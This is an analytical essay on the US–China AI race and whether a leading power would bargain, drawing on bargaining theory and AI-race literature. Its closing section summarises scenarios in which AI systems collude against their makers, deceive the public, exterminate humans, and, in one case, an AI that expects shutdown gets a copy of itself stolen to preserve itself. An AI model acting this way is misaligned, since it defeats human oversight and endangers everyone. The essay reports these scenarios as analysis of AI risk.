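The top American developers are very close. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. By November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

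China's distance from the frontier depends on the test. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder tasks in software and science and more unpublished questions. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) gives the December scores: 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi fell from fourth in the world on the old version of the index to twelfth on the new one.

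The gap between open models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models is also larger on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

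The gap has no clear trend when measured in time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026, it estimated that open models lagged by an average of four months, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that European companies were 6 to 12 months behind in December 2025.

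The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers. In November 2026 it had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. One data center can't establish the national gap, but chip production also suggests that it is wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

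Followers have made up for some of their disadvantage by copying, including by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Qi writes that American companies are now trying to limit such copying and that Chinese developers will have to rely more on their own data, chips and methods. Qi also suspects that American models are pulling ahead because they have begun to help improve their successors.

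There is some evidence for this at Anthropic. In November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to the company's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

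The lag between released models is several months, and at least three American companies are near the top, which suggests a multipolar field. However, public scores leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released. Faster research could also make the same lag represent more progress. If the leader's research speed doubles, and a follower six months behind doubles its own speed six months later, the follower stays six months behind, but those months now contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If the follower never speeds up, then one year after the leader does, it is a year and a half behind at its own speed. Both cases assume a doubling, which is far below Kokotajlo's hundredfold pace.

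## Would an actor that expects to win still have a reason to bargain?

The leading developers are only months apart, so nobody today could count on taking everything. Premises 2 and 3 are about an actor that could, or that expects to be able to soon. Political scientists have long studied a similar question about war, because even a state that is likely to win usually has something to gain by not fighting.

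### What a likely winner would concede

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle that wars are costly but states keep fighting them. Two rational rivals could agree on roughly the outcome they expect from a war and save themselves the cost of fighting it. Suppose a leader and a follower are disputing something worth 1. The leader would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the leader *c*₁ and the follower *c*₂. On average, war is worth *p* − *c*₁ to the leader and 1 − *p* − *c*₂ to the follower. Both sides do better with a deal if the leader's share *x* falls in the range

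*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂

If each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 10 percent of the prize by fighting, any deal that gives the leader between 40 and 60 percent is better for both than war. The follower can get at most 1 − *p* + *c*₁ from a deal, where *p* is the leader's chance of winning and *c*₁ is the share of the prize the leader would lose by fighting. If the leader has a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose 1 percent of the prize, that maximum is 2 percent. As the leader's chance of winning approaches 1 and its losses from fighting approach 0, the follower's share approaches 0.

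Premise 2 is therefore correct for a self-interested actor that is certain to win and can win without losing anything. Certainty alone is not enough, because a leader that was sure to win, but only by destroying a fifth of the prize, would still concede up to a fifth of it to avoid the fight.

This calculation treats a gamble as worth its average result. An actor that dislikes risk would concede more, as an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and both know that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they make a deal. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

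For a side with probability *p* of winning, the gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed 10,000^*p* units. At even odds that is 100 units, so both sides do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. An even split is acceptable to both as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

The same formula implies that a leader would concede at most 10,000 − 10,000^*p* units. The table compares this with the most it would concede if it valued every unit equally, as Bostrom thinks an AI might.

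| Leader's chance of winning | Most a logarithmic leader would concede | Most a linear leader would concede | Least a logarithmic follower would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,900 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 6,019 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 3,690 | 500 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 880 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 92 | 10 | 1.0 |

A leader with linear utility has almost no insurance motive. It will compensate the follower for giving up its chance of victory, but it will offer nothing extra to avoid the risk of losing. It might still make a deal with a follower that fears losing everything, since such a follower would accept very little.

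The leader's figures are the most it would give up, and a follower might get much less. A leader with logarithmic utility and a 99 percent chance of winning would give up as much as 880 units, but the follower would accept anything above 1.1.

Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If two logarithmic rivals each believed they had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no deal would be possible. If they are equally confident, a deal remains possible until each puts its own chances above about 92 percent. If both are linear, a deal fails as soon as each thinks itself even slightly more likely than not to win. The case for bargaining thus depends heavily on how the parties value very large amounts of resources, and nobody knows how future AI systems, or governments that have never faced such a choice, would value them.

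### Why early deals are easier

In Forethought's example, two sides with even odds of winning each need only 100 units to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. The surplus falls to 6,016 if they wait until one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, to 879 at 99 percent, and to zero once the winner is certain.

Forethought argues that waiting reduces the expected surplus from a bargain, whatever the current odds of winning. A side that expected its chances to improve would already have raised its estimate, so neither side can expect the odds to move in its favor. The odds will still change, and a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move toward them increases it. A side that is already ahead may want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share now to make up for what it might gain by waiting.

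The skeptic's argument is therefore strongest against a deal proposed after the lead is clear, and weaker against one made while both parties could still lose. But an early deal is useful only if the eventual winner keeps it.

### Can a promise survive a shift in power?

Suppose the two sides agree on an even split, and a year later one of them has a 95 percent chance of taking everything if it breaks the agreement. To a leader with logarithmic utility, breaking the agreement is now worth 6,310 units and keeping it is worth 5,000. Such a leader would keep the agreement until its chance of success passed about 92 percent, while a leader with linear utility would break it at just over 50 percent. A follower that foresees this may decide to fight while the odds are still even. Powell (2006) finds that in several kinds of commitment problem, large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break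 down and lead to war.

The historical evidence is mixed. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon notes that the Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender from January 1943, largely because they did not believe Hitler would keep a deal. But he also observes that long wars of this type often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if distrust is what keeps them going. These settlements are only limited evidence that an actor expecting to win would bargain, since a side that could easily have destroyed its opponent would have had less need to settle.

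Reputation and sanctions will not hold an actor that can take over the world by cheating. Forethought considers several stronger remedies.

The two powers could grow at the same pace and inspect each other, so that each could punish a small violation before it became a large one. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance with their nuclear arms treaties, and they limited missile defenses so that both would remain vulnerable. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. The technology needed for a decisive lead might be easy to build up in secret. If AI research ran 100 times faster than normal, a violation could also succeed before the other side could respond.

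A more modest version would set an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did this in effect by allowing a review after 30 years. But whoever is stronger at renewal will demand better terms, and both sides may race to be the stronger one.

Each power could instead put AI systems in charge of enforcing the deal. These systems might retaliate against a violation even when retaliation no longer served any purpose, or damage their own country's assets if its government cheated. But it would be difficult to prove to a rival that such a system would do what its owners say. The rival would have to inspect some of the country's most secret software, and a hidden override could make the arrangement worthless.

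A third possibility is an enforcer that both sides build together, such as an impartial military force run by AI systems bound to the treaty. If humans ran a force that strong, its officers could be bribed or replaced, and rival powers would have a very strong reason to try to control it. Forethought hopes that both sides could verify the goals of a jointly designed AI and protect it from tampering. This assumes that engineers can make a very capable AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, which they can't yet do. The enforcer would also be what Bostrom calls a singleton, although one created by agreement.

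Finally, the rivals could develop the most advanced AI jointly, as Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025. Forethought compares this to European countries merging their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Joint development removes the race if the partners put all their work into it. But the leader must give up its lead at the start, and a partner could learn everything, then leave and continue alone. Stalin's rejection of the Baruch Plan also suggests that the weaker side may distrust a shared institution as much as the stronger side does.

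Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mixture of these would work, though it warns that leaders may find the most promising ones too strange or untested. All of them depend on inspection, so Premise 3 is hard to dismiss if a country can prepare a takeover in secret or carry it out within weeks. The premise is much weaker if the preparations take years and need huge, visible data centers.

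### The follower's threat of sabotage

In Fearon's formula, a follower gains leverage from anything that lowers the leader's chance of winning or increases the losses the leader would suffer in winning. Sabotage does both. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that sabotage already gives the major powers a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world through AI could bribe insiders, corrupt the rival's training runs or attack the power plants and cooling systems that its data centers need. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centers.

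The leading actor would find it hard to protect itself. Data centers above ground have no defense against hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. A rival could sabotage construction or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the result might be a standoff that delays superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. They dismiss voluntary pauses because they expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by a threat of force.

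Deterrence of this kind lasts only while the follower can still do serious damage, so it supports early bargains much better than late ones. It also requires the follower to notice the dangerous project in time, so Forethought's worry about secret preparations applies here too. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives another reason for caution about Hendrycks and his coauthors' hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough. In its basic model of the US–China race, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side's best strategy leads to mutual sabotage. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" makes the situation less stable.

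### Does a decisive prize make racing self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the belief in a decisive advantage is a reason not to race. If the first superintelligence will overpower every other military and governments know this, as people who want the United States to race assume, then a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the rival can steal the technology instead, it keeps up and the United States gains nothing by racing.

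A system that could defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman think loss of control is more likely in the scenario racers have in mind, because only very rapid progress would put one country decisively ahead, and rapid progress leaves little time to develop safeguards. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, and democracy might not survive.

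Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspection could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough reason to hold back. Katzke and Futerman emphasize inspection more than commitment devices because they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

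The payoffs are invented, however, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent confident that its rival would too. If racing alone were worth 11, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out where the boundary lies. Each of two countries chooses careful or accelerated development. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If only one accelerates, the careful one has a probability *x*, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost *c* from accidents, misuse or war. Both will accelerate, whatever they expect of each other, if

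(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the careful country has a one-in-four chance of winning, the left side is 20. Restraint is then stable only if the shared cost of acceleration exceeds 20. Even then, a race remains possible, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

A decisive advantage increases *A* and probably reduces *B*, which makes racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman in effect reply that it also increases *c*. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, which they list as a limitation of their model. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments will think the danger grows as fast as the prize. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Katzke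 and Futerman give a similar example, in which the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control but still races because it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build superintelligence. To remove that reason for racing, inspections would have to lower the 20 percent estimate to below 10 percent.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, in any of which one country might succeed. If success in each round is unlikely, the two countries can sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate forever if the other breaks it, provided that careful development benefits them more in the meantime. The threat weakens as success in the next round becomes more likely, because the loser may never get a chance to carry it out.

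### The deals in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo has done as much as anyone to spread the idea of a decisive AI lead, yet both endings of *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote, include a deal between unequal AI systems. In the first ending, the American system, Agent-5, is far more capable than its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2. Neither shares its makers' goals, and they agree to support each other against the humans. They later persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. This is a compromise between two AI systems that would rather not fight each other, though the public thinks it is a peace treaty.

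In the other ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to the people who run it, and DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so they get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In return for a few percent more of the resources, DeepCent-2 will let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government. Neither system trusts the other, so they design a new AI to enforce the treaty, along with chips that can run only that AI, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with the new ones. An appendix explains that cheating would be risky because a side that broke the treaty after replacing 30 percent of its chips would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

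These deals show that Kokotajlo and his coauthors think AI systems could still bargain when one is more capable than the other, and could bind themselves to an agreement. The weaker system gets a smaller share, but it gets something because it has a major power's weapons and factories behind it. The humans in the first ending have no such protection. Once Consensus-1 has no rival, it waits until it is sure of success and then kills almost everyone, much as premise 2 predicts. The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its authors find plausible.

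A 2026 follow-up written with help from Kokotajlo's team, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, includes a similar bargain. A highly capable American AI that expects its developer to shut it down lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then gives its research insights to a weaker Chinese system in return for computing power and protection. The two merge their operations so that neither can betray the other.

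Kokotajlo now recommends a bargain between governments. In July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with him about it, the two countries would make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions and use the extra decade to make AI safe and spread its power more widely.

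Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger does not settle who should stay ahead. The plan would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Forethought's arithmetic does not answer this objection. In that calculation, at even odds, both sides are better off with anything from 1 to 99 percent of the total, so they could still disagree about how to divide almost all of it.
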